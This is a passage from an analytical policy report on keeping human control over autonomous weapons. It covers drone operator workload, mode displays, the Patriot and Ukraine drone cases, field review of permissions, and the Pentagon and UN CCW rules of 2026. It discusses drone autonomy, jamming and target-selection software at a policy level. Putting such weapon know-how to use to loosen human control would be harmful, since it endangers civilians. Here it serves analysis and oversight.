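| Drones | Work arriving in 120 seconds | Load | Average wait |
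|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 seconds | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 80 seconds | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 5 | 100 seconds | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 6 | 120 seconds | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 8 | 160 seconds | 133% | Keeps growing |

If the drones attacked unless someone objected within fifteen seconds, even four would be too many, because the average request would wait more than fifteen seconds before anyone looked at it. These figures come from arithmetic alone, so a unit would have to time its own operators, including tired ones, before relying on the figures.

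A change in posture alone can overload an operator. On peacetime patrol, each of the eight drones might send a request every ten minutes. The operator then has 160 seconds of work in every 600, a load of 27 per cent, and can examine every picture and telephone somebody about the doubtful ones. When the force moves to open combat, the drones find more to report, and each starts sending a request every two minutes. The software, the rules of engagement and the links haven't changed, and the written procedure still requires human approval of each attack. But the operator now has 160 seconds of work in every 120, so approval becomes routine because there isn't time to examine each request properly.

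The records may not show the change. If 98 of every 100 requests are sound, an operator who approves everything is right 98 per cent of the time but, at 240 requests an hour, also approves about five bad attacks an hour. A log that contains only names and decisions looks the same in both postures. If the log also records the time spent on each request, a supervisor can see the typical review time fall from 20 seconds to four and step in.

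The number of drones per operator should therefore depend on posture. Splitting the drones between two operators would bring each one's load down to 67 per cent. Without a second operator, a commander can ground half the drones or narrow the range of targets for which they can request approval. Requests that nobody has reviewed should lapse. All of these measures reduce the force's striking power just when fighting begins, so the commander needs to set the limit in peacetime, before anyone is asking for more attacks.

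### Showing the mode and announcing changes

An operator who sees a label such as "AUTO" knows the name of the mode but not what the system will do next. In the F/A-18 case, a useful display at the command post would have shown that a missile track met the firing criteria, that the next launcher made ready would fire at it, and who could still stop the launch. In the example of the invented battery, Friday's display would show the crew that headquarters couldn't intervene and that only they could.

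Any change that lets the machine do more without a person should come with a sound or a vibration, because operators' eyes are usually busy. The descent signal in the airline experiment shows why a disappearing symbol is a poor warning. But crews will learn to ignore the announcements if the console announces every change, so it should silently list changes that don't affect who or what may fire, for the crew to read later.

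Software can require a second action for the most dangerous changes. The Patriot console could have required confirmation before a launcher became ready while the system was in automatic mode and a target was on the screen. Sarter and Woods doubt the general value of such barriers, since the software can't detect what a person intends and may interrupt at the worst moment. A barrier limited to this one combination would rarely interrupt, but it would take up a second or two in a ballistic missile engagement that may allow fewer than ten.

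Orders need to be worded as carefully as the display is designed. "Ready, hold fire" and "ready, engage" would have been distinct orders in either mode. The Army could have introduced such phrases on the day it put the launchers on standby, with almost no effort or expense.

The Patriot cases and the airline experiment show clearly that poor displays and unannounced mode changes cause errors, but they provide no test of better displays. When Sarter and Woods surveyed the possible remedies, researchers had barely begun to compare them. A military should therefore test its own design on crews before trusting it.

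### Handing over when contact returns

When a lost link comes back, the operator's knowledge of the system may be an hour out of date. Hawley notes that people who have been out of the control loop are slower to notice that something is wrong and take longer to act once they do. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver, who has no real chance to take control but will probably be blamed.

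A handover briefing can reduce this danger if it is short and comes before the transfer of authority. The report that the valley drone sends on reconnecting could serve as the briefing if it also gave the current mode and the drone's next action. The operator would have to repeat both correctly to restore permission to attack. With the invented battery, the crew beside the launchers would keep authority to fire until headquarters had passed the same check. If a missile arrives halfway through the briefing, the crew should stay in charge, because two groups who each think the other is in charge are worse than one group with an incomplete picture.

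The case for such a briefing is inferred from how people behave after a gap, not from a trial. An inexpensive exercise could test it by cutting the link for 20 minutes, changing the mode in the meantime, restoring contact with and without a briefing, and asking each operator what the system will do next.

### Practice in degraded conditions

In the airline experiment, experience helped with everyday tasks. Five of the six pilots in conversion training forgot at least once to switch on the mode that would steer towards a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. The experienced pilots had no comparable advantage in the abandoned take-off, probably because an airline pilot may go years without one. Ordinary service therefore won't prepare a crew for rare failures, so training has to include staged ones.

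The Army's board criticised the "rote drills" in Patriot training, which made crews quick at fixed routines. The British board found that crews had learned to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. The Defense Science Board wanted complex exercises with surprises that crews had not been briefed on. The Army later added situations like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators to question the system's labels. But Hawley found in 2017 that courses were not much longer than before, and that soldiers still left the job before they were fully proficient. In software tests, crews still made the same mistakes as before when events did not follow the script.

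The invented battery's acceptance tests, which mix real and false attacks, could also be used to train crews. The mode would switch while the operator was answering the telephone. Afterwards, the instructor would play back the recording, stop it at several points, and ask the crew which mode they had thought they were in. Their answers can reveal confusion that happened to do no harm, which a score based on correct launches would miss.

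Hawley doubts that even good training is enough. After 35 years of working with Patriot and similar systems, he considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably, because they can't stay alert through hours in which nothing happens. He still accepts automatic fire against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, but he regards an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew as, in practice, fully automatic. A commander whose crews have not recently practiced in automatic mode should judge the risk of using it as if no one were supervising it.

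## Reviewing human control while a war changes the conditions

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have kept changing their drones, software and jamming. The war therefore provides more evidence than laboratory tests do on how well human control works as conditions change. Much of that evidence comes from people who are fighting the war or selling equipment for it, so it matters who made each claim and what they stood to gain.

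### How jamming moved the end of a flight from pilot to software

The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. The radio link is usually worst near the target, where the drone flies low, hills and buildings block the signal, and enemy jammers are close. A pilot who loses the video there will probably miss.

Designers responded by having software steer the final approach. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software compares each camera frame with the last to steer towards it. The drone continues even if jamming then cuts the link. Soldiers in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade use one such drone, Bumblebee, from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), they said its AI can pick out a target, lock on and finish the attack, with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

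The pilot still chooses the target, but has to choose it earlier. Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres a second locks on from 500 metres away and immediately loses its link to the pilot. Nobody can call off the attack for the next 20 seconds. If it locks on from three kilometres, nobody can call it off for two minutes, which is long enough for a family car to pull up beside the target. The longer range makes the drone better at hitting tanks, but it also lengthens the period without human control.

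Fibre-optic drones keep the pilot in control through a thin glass fibre that unwinds behind the drone as it flies. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so radio jamming can't block them. The pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the moment of impact.

The fibre's length limits the drone's range, and the spool uses weight that could have gone to the battery or the explosive. The fibre can also snag on trees or break, cutting off both video and commands, so the drone still needs a fallback. The pilot has to be at or near the other end of the fibre, which is dangerous because both sides hunt drone pilots. Each drone still needs a person's full attention, so fibre doesn't help an army that is short of pilots.

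Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone whose radio link Russian jammers often fail to block, according to Russian military bloggers. The bloggers had little reason to flatter Ukraine, though some wanted to embarrass the people who design Russia's jammers. If they are right, jamming gives armies a reason to adopt autonomy but doesn't force them to, because a better radio link can sometimes solve the same problem and keep a person in control.

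### Four claims about what the software does

News reports use the term "AI drone" for machines that differ greatly in which tasks a person still performs. It helps to separate four claims and grade each one.

| Claim | What a person chooses | What the software chooses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software follows a target that a person chose | The individual target | How to steer to it | Strong |
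| Software finds a lost target again | The individual target, before the drone loses sight of it | Which object in the new picture is the same one | Moderate |
| Software chooses among targets in an area | The area and the types of target | Which object to attack | Moderate that such drones exist, weak on how often or how well they work |
| People have died with no human choice of target | The area, and whether to launch | Whom or what to attack | Weak for Bakhmut; moderate for Zaporizhzhia, depending on what counts as the target |

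People with different interests agree that AI is used to follow targets a human has already chosen, which makes the evidence for this use strong. In a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) describes several Russian and Ukrainian drone models in which AI handles only the "last mile" after a remote pilot has picked the target. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief likewise says that most autonomy in Ukraine is used for the final approach, navigating through jamming or avoiding collisions.

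*Without GPS and constant communication*, a survey of expert opinion by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes "automatic target reacquisition", in which a drone that has lost its link uses its camera to search for the target again. Iryna Terekh, who runs the drone and missile maker Fire Point, told UNN that such a system can recognise a target and make the final approach after a long loss of communication, but that a human has to be involved for now. Because she sells these weapons, her statement that they need human involvement is more credible than her claims about what they can do.

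When the software tries to reacquire a target it has lost, it may lock onto something the pilot did not choose. For example, a pilot might mark the third lorry in a convoy because soldiers are loading shells into it. Smoke then hides the convoy for ten seconds, and when it clears, the software sees five similar lorries in a different order. Whichever one it picks, the log will show that a person selected the target. None of the specialists gave UNN a figure for how often the software picks the wrong one.

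The best evidence on drones that choose among targets in an area comes from wreckage. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency found that a Russian drone called the V2U uses a small commercial computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, to fly and select targets by itself. Verkkouutiset's *Venäjän drooneissa iso muutos* summarises a CSIS analysis, which cites Ukrainian studies of drones that lack the parts needed for remote control but carry enough computing power to recognise objects. CSIS says only that Russia has "possibly" fielded fully autonomous drones. The missing parts show that nobody was steering these drones, but not that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone flying to stored coordinates doesn't need those parts either.

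Evidence from the Ukrainian side is thinner. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* repeats a 2025 Wall Street Journal account of three drones that flew to a Russian position at night and decided among themselves when to strike, though people may well have chosen the position. One specialist interviewed by UNN sees AI selecting targets in practically every video that Ukrainian units release of long-range strikes on Russian supply lines. Another says AI can't yet decide which vehicle to hunt and only heads for whatever best matches a stored image. The units choose which videos to release, so the videos can't show how often the software fails.

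### The reported test near Bakhmut

The claim that drones have killed soldiers without a human choosing the targets comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and supplies drone technology. He spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. New Scientist published the claim on 10 June 2026, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) notes.

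Kokhanovskyy said that in 2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator mode". "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the area the drones searched. He also said in AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that the drones had no video feed or other link, and that his company has not repeated the trial.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town just west of Bakhmut, and says it would be the first publicly reported case of its kind "if confirmed". Later writers have omitted that condition, including Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), whose *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* states as fact that the swarm killed at least two combatants.

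The story is plausible, because a drone that can follow a marked soldier needs only a recognition model and a different setting to attack an unmarked one. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, separately told Kramer that Ukraine had tested an entirely autonomous system. His statement supports the claim that a test took place, but not the claim that it killed people. The drones had no link, so they couldn't send back a record of what they attacked, and any count of the dead must have come from other observers. Kokhanovskyy also had a commercial reason to talk about what his drones can do. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that he was building a battery of 64 interceptor drones, in which a person is needed only at the last step. But he admitted that the trial was never repeated, which makes his account slightly more credible because the admission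 doesn't help him promote his drones.

Video from a second drone, a unit log or a Russian casualty report for the same place and day would help verify his account, whereas a dozen articles repeating it add no evidence.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, aged 41 and 48 according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Kramer's report of 24 August was the first to link the deaths to self-targeting AI. Most later accounts, including those by Meduza and International Business Times, summarise it.

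Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage told Kramer that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that near the station it chose its own aim point, most likely the propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way in.

The hardware is not in doubt for at least two recovered drones, because New York Times journalists photographed the computers inside them and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orin modules. Commanders also noticed that the drones had no antennas. The decisive evidence is the software, which the Russians had left unencrypted. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also reports that investigators could read its object-recognition code. Officials interviewed by Kramer said the code showed which objects the drone had learned to attack, including propane tanks.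 Those officials are at war with Russia, so an examination by outside engineers would make the finding much stronger.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS and a former adviser in Ukraine, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported more broadly that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

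That wording suggests that the machine chose more than the evidence shows. People chose the petrol station, and the software reportedly chose a tank within it. Neither chose the three people who died as targets. The Insider says the drone failed to get around a building, which could also happen to a piloted drone or one sent to fixed coordinates. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described the drone to Kramer as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. Training in a simulated city might explain why the drone hit the building, but nobody has shown this.

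People made the worst decision that day, which was to send a bomb to a petrol station in a city. A human pilot with the same orders would have set out to attack the same place, but might have seen people running for shelter and turned away, which nobody could do with this drone.

The Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia cases are therefore evidence for different things. Software reportedly chose which people to kill near Bakhmut, but the only evidence is one supplier's claim. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better, but the software there chose an object, not a person.

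### How far full autonomy has got

Bondar's later statements are more cautious than the August headlines. Defense Daily reported that she said at a webinar in late 2026 that technology to let drones operate with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise. The webinar was probably CSIS's *Unmanned Systems, U.S. Drone Investment, and Lessons from Ukraine*, on 30 November. A month earlier, in an interview in Шарашенідзе's *Катерина Бондар* (2026), she had predicted more autonomous operations on land, at sea and in the air.

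These statements are consistent, because an army can fly an experimental drone over a city long before it has one that works reliably in smoke, in winter and against decoys. The CSIS analysis of Russia's programme also describes the aim as limited autonomy that works in practice rather than complete autonomy.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, says that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but thinks it is plausible that hundreds or thousands of them will be on it within a few years. One of UNN's specialists doubts that the operator will disappear even in the medium term. He says that if a drone flies 200 kilometres on its own, an error along the way could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

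The disagreement is mostly about speed. The rate of change may matter more for human control than when a drone first counts as "autonomous". An army can move from drones that follow a marked lorry to drones that find lorries themselves through a series of software updates, none of which looks like a decision to remove people from targeting.

### What counts of hits leave out

Ukrainian officials said that by the end of 2025 drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of the enemy targets their forces destroyed, according to The Cipher Brief. Officials who are asking for drones and money have an interest in a high figure. The figure also includes every kind of drone, most of them flown by pilots, so it is little help in judging the role of AI.

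A hit rate for AI guidance would be more relevant, but it can also mislead if it leaves out attacks that nobody saw. Suppose a unit flies 100 attacks with last-mile software. The link holds in 60 of them, and the video shows that 57 struck the right target. The link fails in the other 40, so nobody sees the result. The unit could honestly report 95 per cent accuracy (57 out of 60), but the true figure could be anywhere from 57 per cent, if all 40 unseen attacks failed, to 97 per cent, if they all succeeded.

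On the unseen flights, the software also operated without help, usually under the heaviest jamming, so there is no reason to expect these flights to resemble the rest. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a similar point about responsibility, arguing that once a drone is jammed, nobody can verify what it saw or attacked, and investigators have only the instructions it received before launch.

Evidence of what a drone's software did sometimes survives the attack. A second drone can film the result, troops may later reach the place, and some drones fail to explode. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned a good deal from the wreckage, but they were on the side that the drones had attacked. The Russian unit that launched the drones probably learned less than the investigators did about what the software had done, although only that unit could have corrected it.

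### Reviewing control in the field

Boardman and McNeish, whose NATO paper supplied the working description of human control, include a debrief in every system's life cycle. They want it to cover whether people are using the machine as intended and whether procedures still give them control, as well as how the technology performed. They consider this especially important just after a system enters service, after engineers retrain a model, and when the system moves to a new environment. They also allow for quick design changes and tests in the field when the context changes radically.

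They don't lay down a procedure. For a unit flying armed drones like the one over the invented valley, it might look like this:

| What changed | What the crew does at once | What has to be checked | Who restores the old permission, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| New jamming | Attacks only targets that an operator has marked, from close range | Where the link now fails, and what an unarmed drone does when it fails | The battalion commander, within a day |
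| New software | Flies the new version unarmed and keeps the old one for attacks | How both versions label the same recorded flights, including flights over civilians | The commander and an engineer from outside the company that made it, within days |
| New terrain or season | Has a person confirm every target | How the model labels local vehicles, buildings and farm machinery | The commander, on an engineer's advice, within days |
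| Changed orders | Holds every drone not yet in the air | Whether the stored limits match the new order | The officer who owns the order, before the next launch |

As with a battery's console settings, the drone's limits should be easier to tighten than to loosen. The crew should be able to tighten them within minutes, but restoring the earlier permission should require an officer's approval and some evidence. Requests to give the drone more freedom than it has ever had, such as letting it choose among vehicles by itself, should go to a higher headquarters with a legal adviser, however urgent they are. The manufacturer should explain the software but not approve its use, because it profits from approval.

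If each drone test flight takes four minutes, a unit can fly 30 in two hours. Even if none fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Two hours of testing can therefore show that an update has broken something badly, but it is too little to show that the drone is fit to choose its own targets.

Some changes are hard to notice, so the unit needs a numerical trigger for review. Suppose the software normally loses or confuses its target on 5 per cent of flights, and a new enemy measure raises that to 20 per cent. If the unit holds a review after three or more failures in 20 flights, it would catch the change about 79 per cent of the time, but it would also get a false alarm in about 7.5 per cent of normal batches. Waiting for four failures cuts the false alarms to 1.6 per cent but catches the change only 59 per cent of the time. A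 unit that flies over villages should use the lower threshold and accept the extra reviews.

An enemy that learns about these rules could alter its jamming every morning to keep a unit permanently in the most cautious setting. The commander therefore has to decide in advance on a minimum set of actions the unit may always take, and test them well enough to rely on them. Attacking an individually marked military vehicle from close range could reasonably be one of these actions.

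Boardman and McNeish's tasks during deployment include recording who is responsible for an AI system's effects and providing ways to report misuse or a loss of human control. A useful field record would fit on one page. Along with the log of settings, it would include when somebody noticed the change, the software version, the evidence for restoring the permission, and how many recent flights nobody had observed. It should also name anyone who objected. Soldiers will report that a drone went after the wrong vehicle only if reporting it doesn't get them punished, so commanders have to treat such a report first as information about the machine.

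### Why rapid reassessment is both necessary and hard

Human control needs to be reassessed during an operation because the environment, the command structure and the AI itself, if it adapts, can change. Boardman and McNeish call this reassessment "challenging, but necessary".

Changes in the command structure are easy to overlook, and a review of the machine alone would not reveal them. For example, the drone unit might move from one brigade to another overnight with the same drones, software and orders, but without the officer who knew that the model confuses tractors with launchers.

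Review is difficult during the war because the people who would do it are also flying the missions, tired and under attack. The engineers who understand the software are elsewhere, and the same jamming may make them hard to reach. A proper review also has to cover every system that works with the drone, and the enemy may have changed something else by the time it is finished.

Both armies also have reasons to hurry. According to the CSIS analysis, new Russian drone designs often start in small firms and volunteer projects, and the state takes them over only after they have worked at the front. This produces useful weapons quickly, but it means they are first properly tested among real people. The analysis also describes private drone schools that revise their courses quickly and pass experience between users and developers. People could use the same schools to share warnings about loss of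 control as easily as flying tips.

### Whether danger and shortages justify more delegation

The case for delegating more to machines starts with Ukraine's losses and shortage of soldiers. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief, which blames Rubicon, Russia's elite drone unit, for many such losses. Evacuating a wounded soldier takes one to three days. Front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have, and Fedorov disclosed on taking office that 200,000 troops were absent without leave.

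These figures come mostly from Ukrainian officials and units, and the 70 per cent figure comes from one brigade's worst week. But a defence minister gains little by announcing mass desertion, so the desertion figure is easier to believe than most wartime numbers. It would be wrong to treat operators' lives as minor beside the principle of human control.

The danger to operators is a reason to move them away from the front, not to take away their choice of target. Fedorov's near-term goal was to let operators fly drones from anywhere in Ukraine. Ukrainian ground robots reportedly held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025 while people controlled them from safe places. Where jamming makes remote control unreliable, a distant operator can choose a target and last-mile software can let the drone finish the attack. Remote control and last-mile software provide most of the safety. Letting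 the drone choose the target as well would add some, mainly where the link fails before anyone can see a target.

The shortage of people is a harder argument to answer, because one operator can't properly watch many drones, but it doesn't apply everywhere. Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that searches drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and The Cipher Brief raises the concern that people will approve its findings without really checking them. Checking 12,000 findings for two minutes each would take 400 hours a week, or ten people working 40 hours each. At five minutes per finding, it would take 25 people. Even an army short of soldiers could find that many, so rubber-stamping in this case would largely be a staffing choice.

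The case for delegation is strongest in air defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy an incoming drone without a person approving each shot, and waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to deaths on the ground. The interceptor's target is a machine in the air, people set the rules beforehand, and a mistaken strike will usually destroy another drone. None of these conditions holds for a drone searching for soldiers or lorries near a village.

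The argument lacks a reliable error rate for either side of the comparison. Some experts told Kramer that AI weapons are safer than shells and unguided bombs, which can't detect what they are about to hit. That may be true, but here AI would replace a drone's pilot, so the fair comparison is with a piloted drone, or with one that finishes an attack by itself on a target its pilot chose.

Suppose full delegation saves one operator's life in every 200 missions and raises the share of attacks on the wrong target from 2 to 5 per cent. There would then be six more attacks on the wrong target for each life saved. A commander might accept that over trenches in an area civilians left years ago, where the wrong target is an empty dugout. Over a town, it would mean protecting soldiers by killing the people they are there to defend. Real figures could support either full delegation or human control,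 but neither army has published them.

The Cipher Brief recommends a short written statement for each type of mission, covering where people are in the process, why, and the trade-offs in speed, safety and risk of escalation. That is a sensible minimum, and field reviewers could compare the week's flights with the statement. A unit that wants to delegate more to AI because its operators are dying should record that reason and set an expiry date for the permission.

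## Judging whether human control is sufficient

A commander who renews a unit's permission for another week has to decide whether people still have enough control over its weapons. The NATO group's six dimensions show where control has weakened, but they don't set a minimum level of control. An assessor looking for an official standard will probably start with the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 or a report that a United Nations expert group adopted on 4 September 2026. Both call for human judgment in general terms and let whoever applies them decide how much is enough.

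### What the Pentagon means by "appropriate"

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version kept that phrase from the 2012 version and doesn't define "appropriate". The U.S. government told the UN experts in 2018 that the word is deliberately flexible because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It added that a person can exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

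"Judgment" is an easier test to meet than "control". An officer who thinks carefully before launching a weapon has exercised judgment, but he hasn't controlled the weapon if it then strays outside the limits he set.

The directive's rule on time and area is firmer, because a weapon that can't finish an attack within its limits must stop or ask for further input. But the limits only have to match what the commander and operator intend. An officer could satisfy this rule by authorising the hypothetical battery to fire over the port until 6 p.m., but also by authorising it to fire along the whole coast for a month, if that was what he wanted and the law allowed it.

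Weapons that choose their own targets also need approval from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and from senior officials responsible for policy and for research or purchasing. These officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that tests have shown the weapon to be reliable in realistic conditions, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy defense secretary can waive the process, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need.

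Senior review covers only some changes in conditions. A new variant of an approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially. This rule would not have applied to the invented battery, because its design stayed the same between Monday and Friday. Supervised defence of a fixed site against missiles can also be exempt from senior review altogether. The battery could therefore go from weapons tight to weapons free and lose its link without any senior official reviewing the combination.

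The reported deadline for revising this policy passed in early September 2026, so an assessor should check which text is in force before relying on these rules.

### The UN text, before and after the last week of talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting a "set of elements" for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group's instructions did not specify whether that instrument would be binding.

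The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the use and effects of these weapons. It said states should provide this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system can make by itself, and by confining it to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The system should not be able to change its mission limits significantly without human involvement. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a built-in way to destroy or disable itself. Because the draft joined these last two options with "and/or", a weapon with a self-destruct timer could comply without a radio link.

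The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had earlier asked delegates what the adjective meant. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked whether it allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. He also asked which features of the context should decide how much control is necessary, and when.

The group seems to have dropped the adjective by the time it adopted its report. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial machine transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the American and Brazilian delegates call the standard "control and human judgment". Other remarks at the meeting and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) give an idea of what else changed.

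| Subject | December 2025 draft | Accounts of the adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", which Italy said people exercise directly or indirectly |
| Duration, area, targets and number of attacks | States should limit all four | Brazil spoke of "a baseline of measures"; the chair's summary didn't name these limits |
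| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, or self-destruction or self-deactivation | The chair's summary didn't name this either |
| A system changing its own mission limits | No significant change without a person | France listed limits on this among the missing elements |
| Effects nobody can anticipate and limit | States may not use such a weapon | Brazil said the report fell short of recognising this ban |
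| Ethics, design and development | The draft covered all three | Human Rights Watch says the references are gone |

These accounts don't show whether the final report kept the limits on duration, area, targets and deactivation. Panama complained that the report lacked guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice, so any limits it kept may be general. An assessor should take the wording only from the final report, which is easy to confuse with other documents. The UN's disarmament office lists it alongside two earlier drafts and two versions of the rolling text (UNODA, 2026).

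Negotiators may have dropped an important paragraph on mission limits on the last evening. In a United Nations transcript from 4 September, hours before adoption, Türkiye said it understood the paragraph to still allow autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised. A week later, France named systems changing their mission limits as a subject for future work. If negotiators did drop the paragraph, they removed the measure that matters most for a jammed weapon, because limits that people set in advance provide little control if the system can change them.

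Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. It says the final version omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil said every earlier version included reliability, predictability and traceability, but none of these words appears in the December draft, so negotiators probably added or restored them in 2026. Human Rights Watch also says the scope shrank from all international law to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. But the chair and Brazil described the report's standard for human control as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is somewhat wider than humanitarian law.

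According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the chair removed one disputed paragraph because of its wording. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had. This deletion was therefore not a concession to opponents of regulation. Austria regretted it because the paragraph had covered manufacturing.

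The definition of an autonomous weapon ended up stronger. Before the group adopted the report, the chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on its purpose or primary function. The invented battery would therefore count as an autonomous weapon on both Monday and Friday, because it can fire automatically whether or not anyone has switched that setting on. The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to do, so the same weapon could be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and autonomous under the group's.

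### Which governments want binding rules

By the end of the September session, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were members of the convention, or 55 per cent of its membership. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 66 members in support.

Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way and weaken it. Brazil called more talks without a negotiating mandate unacceptable, and Mexico and New Zealand took similar positions. Singapore, which also wants binding rules, raised the most practical objection, that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. Supporters can reply that a treaty might still affect what those states' allies buy, though this has not been shown.

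Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law is enough and that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Türkiye said that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and should not mean constant direct control at every phase of use. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a treaty.

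The American delegation praised the passages on human judgment. It asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges on national practice. It also said the group still had to work out when a modified system needs a new review, which is a gap in Directive 3000.09 too. The United States neither accepted nor rejected a treaty in that statement, though the press reported that it opposed binding rules in November.

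The Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) argues that the person using an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The organisation's working paper for the September session (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning systems that target people directly and restricting the rest to military objectives "by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, but a civilian lorry becomes one only through its use, for example when soldiers load it with shells, and a machine would have to understand that use. Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that target people, along with any that humans can't meaningfully control.

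### The conference of November 2026

At a five-day meeting in Geneva that ended early on Saturday 21 November, the convention's members gave the expert group another two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the group will recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take, which could be a binding protocol.

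Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so members settled on "develop". It also reports that most countries supported a binding agreement, which the United States and Russia opposed. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the conference.

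Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states backed negotiations. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, so treaty supporters could move the talks there. Russia has said that would be counterproductive, and South Africa, which wants a treaty, also warned against splitting the work between forums.

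An assessor will therefore have no new treaty to apply until at least 2028. Existing humanitarian law still binds every state, and the September report can serve as a checklist, although it creates no obligations.

### National policy in 2026

The United States is changing its practice faster than the UN can agree on wording. According to the press report on the targeting doctrine of April 2026, the Pentagon foresees AI initiating some actions while people monitor them. An assessor would then have to ask whether someone could have stopped an attack, rather than whether someone approved it.

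On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. The timetable is known only from a memo that the news site DefenseScoop obtained. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo says the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass any.

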